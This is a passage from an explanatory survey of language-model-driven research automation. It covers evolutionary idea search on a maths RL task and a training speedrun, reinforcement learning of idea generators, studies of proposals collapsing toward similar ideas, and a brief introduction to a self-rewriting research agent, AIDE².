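$$N_{\text{combine}} = \lfloor a_t N \rfloor, \qquad N_{\text{explore}} = N - N_{\text{combine}}$$

The share $a_t$ starts at one half and rises over the search. For the first group, the prompt contains earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and the model writes variants that combine their strengths. For the second group, the program puts a random sample of earlier ideas in the prompt and asks for a completely different idea.

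Si and colleagues ran the search with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each search ran for ten epochs, with batches of 50 ideas on the mathematics task and 80 on the speedrun task. Each model therefore produced 500 ideas for the mathematics task and 800 for the speedrun task.

Selection is less strict than in DLMA, which kept only the ten best plans. Throughout the search, any idea that beats the original baseline can become a parent. On the speedrun task, where the baseline loss was 3.255, one idea added a shared embedding for each cluster of words and reached 3.252. It qualified as a parent just as an idea at 3.15 would, although a difference of 0.003 could easily be noise.

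### The best results and the room left

| | Mathematics accuracy | Time to a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best program from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics comes from a graduate course at Stanford, where students had the same assignment and training time limit. Every accuracy reported for a single idea is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests a validation set of 500 problems. The search's best program would then have solved 347 of them and the best student's 344. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the two are practically equal. The search's gain of about 107 problems over the baseline is far too large to be noise.

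On the speedrun task, the search made training 1.8 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 17 times for the human record. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the way from the baseline to the record, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain why any of the models levelled off on this task.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, which optimised for low loss after 25 minutes instead of the shortest time to a loss of 3.28. The search also could not install new software packages, and its executor struggled with system-level optimisations. Even allowing for these differences, a gap of more than nine times leaves much to discover.

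On the mathematics task, it is more plausible that there was little room left for improvement. The students and the search worked separately and reached almost the same accuracy, which may be close to the limit for a model of this size in the time allowed.

### Which models levelled off

Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving on both tasks, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Opus's best speedrun program, with a loss of 3.141, came in epoch 9, the last of ten (numbered from zero). The search stopped while its speedrun results were still improving.

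Sonnet reached its 69.4% in epoch 2, within its first 150 ideas, and none of the remaining 350 beat it. It had discovered that a simpler algorithm worked better than GRPO in this setting. This algorithm still compares each answer with the group's average, but omits importance reweighting and clipping, which correct and limit updates when the model has changed since it wrote the answers. Sonnet used this finding in every later epoch and tuned the settings around it.

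Luck may have made this plateau seem to start earlier than it did. Each program's score is its highest accuracy at any point in training, and the record is the highest of hundreds of scores. With a standard error of two points, a program whose true accuracy was 67% could reach 69.4% by chance, and slightly better programs might then score lower. Repeating the top few runs would show whether later programs were better.

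A curve that levels off early can still end higher than one that keeps rising. Opus's best accuracy on the mathematics task was 61.6%, nearly eight points below Sonnet's, and GPT-5's was 60.0%. In the earlier test without search, the best of Sonnet's 50 ideas had already scored 60.4%, slightly below what Opus reached after searching through 500.

### Tuning settings or changing the algorithm

Si and colleagues had a language model sort the ideas into hyperparameter ideas, which change the program's existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which require new code. The table gives accuracy for mathematics and validation loss (lower is better) for the speedrun.

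| Task and model | Hyperparameter ideas | Their average | Their best | Average of algorithmic ideas | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Mathematics: Sonnet | 41.1% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics: Opus | 3.7% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Speedrun: GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Speedrun: Sonnet | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
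| Speedrun: Opus | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Sonnet's best result in mathematics came from a hyperparameter idea, so GPT-5 and Opus could have matched it just by changing existing settings. They rarely proposed such changes. About 205 of Sonnet's 500 ideas were of this kind, compared with 25 of GPT-5's and fewer than 20 of Opus's. The best results from GPT-5 and Opus, around 60%, therefore reflect the ideas they generated, since the same executor could produce a much better result.

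On the speedrun task, algorithmic ideas were the riskier kind. Their average loss was well above the baseline for all three models, yet they produced the best program for GPT-5 and Opus. A search for a single best result can succeed despite many such failures, but they hurt a method that rewards a good average. This difference becomes important in the reinforcement-learning experiment.

The tuning could get very narrow. Sonnet's best speedrun program, for example, lowers one setting, weight decay, from 0.1170 to 0.0210 at exactly 59.65% of the way through training. Some model-written ideas resembled recently published methods, even though the models had no literature search. Si and colleagues did not assess whether the ideas were novel. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), presents the same experiments and concludes that the search "does not yet discover fundamentally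 new methods".

### Search compared with blind sampling

Si and colleagues compared evolutionary search with an equal number of fresh ideas, which the DLMA study never did. Using GPT-5 on the speedrun task, they compared the first three epochs of the search with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas. Both started at about the same level, and the search was clearly ahead from the second epoch onwards. Counting ideas is a reasonable way to equalise the budgets here, because training runs account for most of the cost.

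The published examples suggest why the search did better. The most effective single change the paper lists for Opus lowered the loss by 0.016. Opus's best program lowered it by 0.114 and combined about a dozen changes, including wider layers, extra connections between distant layers, a higher learning rate and an average of the model's weights over training. The search could collect these changes over several epochs, while an idea generated independently would have to contain them all at once.

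Blind sampling would have trouble catching up later. If scores followed a normal distribution, its expected best score would rise by 0.38 standard deviations between 80 and 240 ideas, and by another 0.37 between 240 and 800. But the comparison covers one model on one task and stops after three epochs, so it does not show how large the search's advantage was once GPT-5 had levelled off.

### Reinforcement learning raised the average

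In the second experiment, Si and colleagues used GRPO again, this time to train Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, to write better ideas. In each epoch, the model received the baseline code and wrote 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for the speedrun task, and the executor ran them in parallel. One speedrun epoch could occupy 1,024 GPUs. Each idea's reward was its score, or zero if it failed to run.

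| | Mean reward at the start | Mean reward at the end | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.253 | 0.343 | 40 |
| Speedrun | 0.194 | 0.246 | 68 |

The best reward in each epoch fluctuated with no clear upward trend, even though training went through about 10,000 ideas for mathematics and 8,700 for the speedrun. DLMA showed the opposite pattern on the ACL form, where the maximum rose while the mean levelled off. Someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that the DLMA loop had stalled and that reinforcement learning was succeeding.

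The mean reward can rise even if no idea gets better, because failed ideas count as zero. On the speedrun task, the baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran matched the baseline, a rise from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would account for the entire gain. For mathematics, the corresponding rise is from 53% to 71%. The paper describes the speedrun gain as a fall in average validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these figures are the reciprocals of the mean rewards, which include failed ideas, so they do not measure how well the trained models performed.

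The reward also discourages ambition. Suppose the model can choose between a safe idea that always runs and matches the baseline, and an ambitious one that runs with probability *p* and then equals the best program from Opus's whole search. The ambitious idea has the higher expected reward only if

$$\frac{p}{3.1407} > \frac{1}{3.255} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.965$$

Even an idea that matched the best one in the search would be a worse choice if it crashed 5% of the time. On the mathematics task, such an idea needs to run without crashing only 69% of the time to be worth choosing, because a large gain in accuracy raises the reward much more there.

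### How the ideas narrowed

Two ideas came to dominate the speedrun task. One replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of keeping the values inside a network within a steady range. The other averaged the model's weights over the course of training. Together they made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first epoch and 119 of the 128 in the last.

Weight averaging was a sensible idea, since all three models' best speedrun programs in the evolutionary search combined it with many other changes. After reinforcement learning, the model kept proposing weight averaging but wrote few ideas that could have been combined with it. The two ideas already made up 40% of the ideas in the first epoch, so the model repeated itself even before training.

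The model's reasoning also became much shorter, while its descriptions of ideas stayed about the same length. To find out why, Si and colleagues compared the 30% of ideas from the first 20 epochs that had the longest reasoning with the 30% that had the shortest. Ideas with longer reasoning more often failed to run. They suggest that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which were harder to implement, so training favoured short reasoning. They did not test this by changing the length of the reasoning directly, but it fits the incentives that the reward creates.

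A more reliable executor might not prevent this narrowing. *REI* (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to recommender systems, and reinforcement learning again concentrated its proposals on a few families of methods the model already preferred. The paper attributes this to quick rewards. Changing the loss formula improves the measured result at once, whereas modelling several interests for each user may bring a smaller gain at first and a larger one only after further work.

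### Attempts to keep the ideas varied

Si and colleagues tried three remedies, all on the mathematics task:

- They added randomly chosen ideas from the previous epoch, with their results, to the prompt. This produced no significant improvement in the early epochs.
- They gave a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- They subtracted a penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous epoch. Similarity stayed steady and accuracy generally rose, though not markedly faster than in the main experiment.

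The researchers stopped these runs early because they saw no clear gains, so the results are weak evidence against the remedies, especially as the main experiment took 40 epochs to raise the mean by 0.09. The count of repeated ideas also comes from the speedrun task, where nobody tried the remedies. In addition, a model can avoid a penalty on shared words by describing the same idea differently.

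Training the model that proposes ideas can also help a search get further. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3.5-9B that edited a small training program over 80 iterations. The measure is bits per byte, another form of prediction error where lower is better.

| Version of the model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9965 | 0.9825 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.9829 | 0.9788 |

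The original model stalled when it did not reason before proposing an edit. Either fine-tuning or reasoning was enough to get past the stall, and using both worked best. The search procedure was the same in each case, so the stall was at least partly due to the model that proposed the edits. The benefit of reasoning here also suggests that the loss of reasoning in the reinforcement-learning experiment was harmful, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

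### Good ideas that fail in execution

Most crashes happened when an idea required complicated changes or software that the environment did not support. One of Opus's failed ideas was to mix information from the previous two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer, which closely resembles the "canon layer" that Allen-Zhu described in a 2025 paper. The executor never produced a working version, so the search could not test whether the idea was any good.

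Ideas that run can also get misleading scores. Sonnet proposed a bonus for answers that differ from others to the same problem, an idea similar to a published method. It scored 19.2%, far below the baseline's 48.0%. The idea was implemented and run only once, so we can't tell whether the low score came from the idea itself or from the code and settings.

In the DLMA paper's bilevel problem, an idea's score is that of its best possible implementation, but the executor scores only the one it happens to produce. These two scores are closest for simple ideas, so a search guided by the executor's scores will tend to favour simple changes even when a complex one has more potential. The search's plateau therefore partly reflects the coding model's skill.

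### Do the gains survive longer training?

Si and colleagues caution that ideas that work in small experiments may not help at a larger scale or on other data. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concern in *Auto-Research Arena* by training the results of short searches for longer.

Their benchmark uses a language model with 50 million parameters and sets nine separate goals, such as using fewer parameters, less training data or less memory. A program qualifies only if its prediction error stays below a fixed limit. Each search can run 100 experiments, and each experiment trains a model for up to ten minutes on one GPU.

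Chen and colleagues retrained six winning programs from scratch, unchanged, for an hour. After 30 minutes, all six were ahead of the reference program. The best had reached a quality that the reference took about 48 minutes and considerably more data to reach. By the end of the hour, all six had fallen behind, with between 0.937 and 0.977 bits per byte against 0.930 for the reference. At least two had schedules that cut the learning rate to zero or nearly zero before 30 minutes, so they could learn little more after that.

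The ideas in these programs were more durable. In another experiment, the researchers compiled ideas from the short searches into a library and gave it to an agent, which could combine, change or discard them. The agent then ran a new search, training each candidate for up to an hour. Its best design reached 0.911 bits per byte with the same number of parameters as the reference.

With the library, none of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the reference, but 44 of 56 did in the second and all 25 did in the sixth. The agent had to adapt the library's ideas and select them again under the new conditions. Chen and colleagues do not describe an equally long search without the library, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the earlier ideas rather than the new search.

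This search also had diminishing returns. Some of the designs along the way had these scores:

| Design | Bits per byte | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.92950 | |
| Shared embedding and redistributed capacity | 0.91917 | 0.01033 |
| Capacity distributed differently across layers | 0.91391 | 0.00526 |
| Extra embeddings only at selected layers | 0.91220 | 0.00171 |
| Further tuning | 0.91122 | 0.00097 |
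| Two half-width sublayers per block | 0.91121 | 0.00001 |

The last difference is too small to mean anything with one run per design, as the researchers themselves point out.

For the speedrun results, this suggests that structural changes, such as extra connections between layers, may be worth reusing, while settings tuned to a 25-minute run may not be. Opus's best program contains both kinds of change. The hour-long test only partly addresses the caveat, because the models trained for up to six times as long but were no larger.

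### Newer models and other search procedures

Newer models have since superseded all three in the original search. *Auto-Research Arena* ran similar searches with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its results show how much the outcome depends on the harness, but not how far these models would get on the speedrun or mathematics task, because its tasks were different. For four of the harnesses, the table gives the smallest qualifying model, in millions of parameters, and the shortest training time, in seconds. The reference has 50.33 million parameters and trains in 600 seconds.

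| Harness | Opus 5: parameters | Opus 5: time | GPT-6 Astra: parameters | GPT-6 Astra: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | 13.91 | 240 | 19.84 | 420 |
| Sequential search | 15.15 | 210 | 15.28 | 330 |
| GEAR | 13.20 | 270 | 18.61 | 240 |
| Heuresis | 17.83 | 270 | 33.03 | 420 |

AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, ranked first overall with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. One likely reason for the drop is that it ran an average of 85 experiments per goal with Opus 5 and only 30 with GPT-6 Astra. Sequential search, which keeps a single program and tries one change at a time, came second with both models. More elaborate ways of organising a search did not reliably improve its results. Each harness stayed fixed during its search, unlike agents that rewrite their own code.

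With Opus 5, GEAR, an evolutionary method, and AutoScientists were still finding smaller models near the end of their searches. A conventional hyperparameter tuner with the same goal stopped improving relatively early, and its final model had 26 million parameters, about twice as many as theirs. Part of its plateau came from being able to choose only from a predefined set of settings.

The training-time goal is measured coarsely, much like DLMA's half-point scores. With Opus 5, GEAR reached 270 seconds after 12 experiments and never recorded a better time. The benchmark checks quality only every 30 seconds of training, so GEAR could have made training somewhat faster over the next 88 experiments without changing its score. Three other harnesses also finished at 270 seconds, and one of them got there only on its 99th experiment. Sequential search reached 210 seconds, which shows that the others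 could still have improved.

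## Experiments on why the proposals become alike

When Si and colleagues trained a model to write better speedrun ideas, two ideas went from making up 51 of the 128 proposals in an epoch to 119. Training rewarded those ideas, so we can't tell whether the model's proposals would have become alike without a reward. The same problem arises when an evolving pool fills up with similar plans. They may be the ones that score best, or the model may simply keep writing them. Removing selection separates these two explanations.

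### Three hundred mutations without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked a language model to change a short program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 mutations. They accepted every valid mutation, whether or not it improved the program. Each prompt contained only the current program and the rules of the programming language, so the model could not see earlier versions.

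The programs steer an agent around a grid. One of them makes the agent turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise move forward, then keep turning right until there is a resource ahead. Changing "left" to "right" gives a new program with the same skeleton, which is what remains when one blanks out the individual actions, directions and sensor tests. Adding another loop gives a new skeleton. With four tests, three directions and four actions to choose from, this skeleton alone allows

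$$4^2 \times 3^2 \times 4^3 = 9{,}216$$

different programs.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which made 150 chains. In most chains, the number of distinct programs rose for the first 50 to 100 steps and then levelled off. The model wrote fewer than 100 distinct programs in 71% of chains and used fewer than 20 skeletons in 87%. Gurkan and colleagues also ran a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a random new piece. It averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the language allowed much more variety than the model produced in most chains.

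They describe this behaviour in terms of attractors, sets of states that a process tends to enter and then stay in. Suppose a model usually changes "turn left" to "turn right", and "turn right" to "turn left". A chain that starts from program A then runs A, B, A, B and so on. Every mutation changes the program, yet 300 mutations produce only two programs, which share one skeleton. One of the published chains did almost exactly this, alternating between the same two programs for most of the run after a short series of new ones. Because a model samples its output, a chain can leave such a cycle, but the model's usual changes tend to bring it back.

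The wording of the instruction made a large difference. These are averages over 30 chains for each of four instructions:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
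| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

When the instruction included the word "exploratory", the model matched the classical operator. The other three instructions ask for small changes, so the model was partly following instructions. But small changes need not lead back to earlier programs. In the example above, a single test, direction or action can be changed in 19 ways, and a chain that picked among them at random would seldom return to the same program. The effect of wording was also hard to predict, and instructions with nearly the same meaning could give very different results.

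This is good evidence that a model can narrow a search even without selection. It doesn't show that the lost variety was useful, because Gurkan and colleagues never tested whether the programs worked, and random mutation produces plenty of variety in useless code. They also leave open whether selection would move a chain out of an attractor or keep it there.

### Different candidates with the same approach

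Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, looked for the same pattern in loops that do select, using computed scores instead of a judge's opinion. They distinguish candidates from principles, the design ideas that families of candidates share. For GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip, one principle is to split the data into parallel blocks and merge the partial results. Dozens of kernels can follow this principle with different block sizes. For molecules, the principle is the scaffold, the core structure that stays the same while the attached groups change.

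To measure how concentrated a set of candidates is, they calculate an effective number of principles. If $\pi_p$ is the share of candidates that follow principle *p*, then

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_p \pi_p \ln \pi_p\Big)$$

Fifty molecules split evenly between two scaffolds have an effective number of 2. If 49 share one scaffold and one has the other, the effective number is 1.10.

A run shows "strong support" for collapse if it meets all three of these conditions:

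- Its best result is well below a known solution. For molecules, this means a score under 4.3 when the best known molecule scores 4.699. For kernels, it means taking at least twice as long as an expert's kernel.
- Its best candidates follow few principles, with an effective number of at most three scaffolds among the top 50 molecules or two approaches among the ten fastest kernels.
- Its best result almost stops improving with at least 30% of the budget left.

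A run that is well below the known solution but meets only one of the other conditions generally gets "limited support".

| Task | Runs | Strong | Limited | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Residence-hall network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Dolphin network | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Both network tasks were to find a few members whose average state tracks that of the whole network. The dolphin network has 62 members and the task was to choose four, which gives 557,845 possible sets, few enough for a computer to check them all. The searches on this network also settled on a few members and levelled off early, but their average errors were within about 5% of the best possible. They had narrowed because little improvement was left, though without a known optimum their curves would have looked much like those of a stuck search.

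On four kernel tasks, 48 of the 80 runs with the four main models met all three conditions. Another 16 were concentrated and far behind the expert, but levelled off too late to count. On a fifth kernel task, included as a control, all 25 runs produced a kernel that took less than half as long as the expert's, so none counted as collapsed. Ran and colleagues report some support for collapse in 78.3% of 161 runs and strong support in 55.3%. Those 161 runs cannot include either control task, so the percentages apply only to tasks with known room for improvement.

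The proposals became alike in approach more than in text. The fastest kernels from GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B still differed considerably as text, with an average distance of 0.55 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effective number of approaches among them was barely above one. On the molecule task, the effective number of scaffolds fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6 with the four main models.

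Part of this fall comes from selection, because the count covers only the best 50 molecules. If one scaffold scores well, its variants will fill those places even if the model still proposes others. But the proposals also became more repetitive. Early in the runs, 50% to 89% of 1,000 consecutive proposals were distinct molecules, depending on the model, and by the end only 7% to 39% were.

A count of scaffolds can also miss a narrow search. PiEvo, an optimiser that keeps an explicit list of principles, ended with an average of 31 effective scaffolds. But in one run, 90% of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building molecules around large rings, and the best score was only 3.898. PiEvo revises its principles when results differ from its predictions, so a strategy that does as badly as predicted does not trigger a revision.

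The kernel runs suggest that a search can neglect a better approach if the first attempt at it is slow. The loop usually wrote dozens more kernels using a new approach when the first one beat the current best, but only a handful when the first one was slower. The expert's approach was introduced 18 times and was slower than the current best in 16 of them, yet it later produced the fastest kernel of the run in 11. The link between a slow first attempt and fewer later ones is only an association, since some of the abandoned approaches may not have been worth pursuing. But it fits the problem Si and colleagues had with their executor, where a poor first implementation could make a good idea look bad.

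### Adding diversity or supplying a better principle

Ran and colleagues then changed the search in two ways. First, they tried to make the proposals on the molecule task more varied. The table compares their attempts with the original search.

| Version | Runs | Strong | Limited | Not established | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, four models | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4.03 |
| Some proposals written without parents | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 4.05 |
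| Web and database search | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4.11 |
| Higher temperature, three models | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4.09 |
| Two models proposing together | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.17 |
| MCCE | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.29 |

Ran and colleagues call the benefits limited and inconsistent. The diagnoses are a little more favourable, as web search reduced strong support from 16 of 20 runs to 9 of 20. But web search raised the mean best score by only 0.08, while the original search was 0.67 below the best known molecule. The pair of models did no better than one of the two, GPT-4o, which averaged 4.19 alone. MCCE, which combines several models with reinforcement learning, scored highest and kept improving for longest, though its best molecules still shared one or two scaffolds. MCCE is a different algorithm, so variety may not explain its better scores.

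In the second intervention, the researchers told the model which design principle lay behind the best known solutions without revealing the solutions themselves. These are the mean best scores for molecules:

| Model | No hint | Hint after 40% of the budget | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
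| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 |

With the hint, DeepSeek matched the best known score in every run. It had therefore plateaued because its search had not come up with an idea that it was able to use. The same hint did not help Qwen, so the missing idea cannot have been Qwen's only obstacle. On the residence-hall network, however, a hint reduced Qwen's average error by 53% but did not help Sonnet.

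For kernels, a hint naming the expert's approach improved 13 of 41 runs and made 9 worse when it was given after the search had narrowed. It improved 14 of 46 runs and made 21 worse when it was given from the start. A vaguer message worked better from the start, improving 28 of 48 runs, making 12 worse and cutting the typical running time by about 14%. It warned that the search might have settled too early and encouraged a fundamentally different approach without naming one. A model may be unable to write a fast version of the expert's approach, so it benefits more from a message that lets it choose an approach it can implement.

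### What entropy measures

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents with more varied ideas get better results. It analyses 11,000 runs, using six models and two agent frameworks, on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent first drafts up to five solutions, then debugs and improves them. Its medal rate is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal against the human competitors.

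The researchers recorded which kind of machine-learning model each draft planned to train, then calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of drafts that planned architecture *i*. Take five drafts, three of which plan a convolutional network, one a transformer and one a set of decision trees. The entropy is

$$-0.6 \log_2 0.6 - 2 \times 0.2 \log_2 0.2 = 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

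The entropy would be 0 if all five planned the same architecture and 2.32 if each planned a different one. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the same effective number that Ran and colleagues use, which here is 2.6 architectures.

Runs with higher entropy tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57, or 0.72 when the researchers used a normalised score instead of medals. The more successful models (o3 and the two GPT-OSS models) also planned more distinct architectures in their first five drafts, an average of 3.5 compared with 2.8 for the other three. These results don't show that varied ideas cause better results, because a stronger model may both propose more architectures and write better code. The same objection applies to *FML-bench* (2025), which reports a similar association on five research tasks.

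The entropy values, mostly between 2.5 and 4.5 bits, are also too high to describe five drafts for one task, so they must combine drafts from many tasks. Suppose an agent plans five convolutional networks for an image task and five sets of decision trees for a task with tabular data. Its entropy is 1 bit, although it tried only one approach to each task. A second agent that plans three networks and two sets of trees for each task has a lower entropy, 0.97 bits. High entropy can therefore come from suiting the method to the task, which would improve results without any variety of ideas within a task. The count of distinct architectures per task avoids this problem, and it also correlated with the medal rate.

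### Asking an agent for similar ideas

To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompts of agents based on DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the tasks. The normal prompts included descriptions of the agent's earlier drafts, a request to vary them, and instructions to make the first draft simple and later ones more complex. For the low-diversity version, the researchers removed the request and instructions, and told the agent to use its earlier drafts to come up with similar ideas. The share of tasks with at most two architectures among the drafts rose from 40% to 70%.

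| Framework | Medal rate, normal | Medal rate, low diversity | Valid submissions, normal | Valid submissions, low diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA Greedy | 45.5% | 38.6% | 98% | 92% |
| AIRA MCTS | 47.0% | 38.6% | 98% | 90% |

The experiment was an intervention, so differences between models cannot explain the result. But about half of the fall in medals came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying T5, a language model, and repeatedly ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but had other approaches to fall back on. Varied ideas thus gave the agents a better chance of finding something they could implement, which is a different benefit from discovering a better method.

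Trying different approaches protects an agent against failing to implement any one of them. Suppose it can implement each of two approaches with a probability of 60%, independently. If all its drafts use the same approach, and so succeed or fail together, it gets a working solution 60% of the time. If it tries both approaches, the probability rises to $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$. The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes a better programmer, to less than five percentage points at 95% reliability. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that variety will then matter more for exploring possible solutions, but their experiment doesn't test this.

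In another experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers removed all three features that encourage variety from the AIRA Greedy agent, including its view of earlier drafts, but did not ask it for similar ideas. The medal rate stayed between 44% and 46% at five temperatures from 0.05 to 2. The harm in the main experiment therefore seems to come from telling the agent to repeat itself. The study is good evidence that forcing ideas to be alike hurts performance, but much weaker evidence that making a normal agent's ideas more varied would improve it.

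### Whether agent frameworks widen the range of ideas

Research agents often have to choose what to study, whereas in a competition the problem is given. Tang and Yang (*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, 2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, each from five papers on a related topic. They compared a single prompt with four agent frameworks that criticise, discuss or rank ideas over several steps. One of the frameworks was a version of Co-Scientist that ran on GPT-5.4 and four open models instead of Gemini.

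In these experiments, breadth is the average cosine distance between ideas in the same area, and distance from the starting papers is the cosine distance between an idea and the average of the five papers.

| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
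| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

All four frameworks produced ideas further from the starting papers than the single prompt did, but only Co-Scientist and ResearchAgent produced a clearly wider range of ideas. ResearchAgent closed nearly half the gap to the human papers. Agent Laboratory had some of the strongest instructions to be original, asking for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers but covered the narrowest range, so they mostly moved away in the same direction.

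This comparison does not isolate the effect of iteration or of asking for novelty. Every prompt, including the single one, asked for novel ideas. The single prompt also lacked the literature search that all the other frameworks had. Retrieval might therefore explain the greater distance from the starting papers, although in EvoGens it had little effect without instructions on where to search.

The comparison with people also has a weakness. Each human paper had its own authors, while a few models wrote all the ideas in a fixed format, and similar wording can reduce the distance between embeddings. But even ideas from different models had an average distance of 0.570, which is below the human figure, so one model's style cannot explain the whole gap. Although 90.4% of the ideas had a new method, only 10.5% had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, which also suggests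 that the gap is not just a matter of style.

Other researchers have varied the process more directly, with mixed results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, tested an agent that revised its ideas twice to make them bolder. The revisions made the ideas much less diverse, much as Agent Laboratory's ideas moved in the same direction. In contrast, *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each increased the diversity of research ideas. The results may differ because repeating one instruction pushes every idea the same way, while different critics can push ideas in different directions, but neither study tested this explanation.

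### Do stronger models repeat themselves less?

Gurkan and colleagues also ran their mutation chains with seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning wrote up to 301 programs, counting the starting one, with 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models they tested with and without it. They conclude that smaller models and models without reasoning converge more. The evidence about size is weak, since Sonnet 4 was the most repetitive and is not among the smallest of the seven. They also ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction.

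*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* supports the finding about reasoning with a much larger experiment, covering more than 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Going from low to high reasoning effort increased the distance between ideas on the same topic by 13% to 36%, without a detectable change in LLM judges' ratings of originality, feasibility or clarity. Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks the model for several answers along with their probabilities, produced at least as much variety at low effort as high effort did, while using at least 80% fewer reasoning tokens.

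The benefit of reasoning is less clear once a loop includes selection. In the molecule experiments by Ran and colleagues, turning on reasoning raised Sonnet 5's share of distinct molecules from 12% to 20%, but the effective number of scaffolds fell from 2.6 to 1.7 and the best score did not improve. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, produced 83% distinct molecules, compared with 12% to 34% for the four newer models, and had a higher mean best score. Yet nearly all of its best molecules shared a single scaffold, so its greater variety was mostly superficial. The models differ in many ways besides age, and Ran and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

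GPT-5.4, the strongest model that Tang and Yang tested, produced the narrowest range of research ideas. The breadth of its ideas was 0.067 below that of the human papers, compared with 0.027 to 0.054 below for the four smaller open models. The literature near its ideas was also the most highly cited, about as highly cited as later human work. This may be because a stronger model is better at recognising which directions look promising and therefore chooses them more often. A single plan from such a model may be better, but generating many plans helps less because similar plans add little to the expected quality of the best one.

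Training can also widen a model's range of ideas. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas raised its coverage of seven research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943 on a normalised scale. Without random changes to the model's actions early in training, coverage was 0.099 lower. Si and colleagues' training, which rewarded only the measured result, narrowed the range of ideas. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that a model can lose variety because of what its training rewards, and that a larger model trained in the same way would not necessarily regain it.

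## AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites its own code

In almost every experiment so far, people wrote the search procedure, and it stayed the same throughout the run. If a loop stalls because it builds on the wrong candidates or clutters its prompts with old failures, running it for longer may not help. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, is designed to improve the procedure itself. One agent rewrites another agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on a set of research tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports seven successive improvements in an eight-day run.

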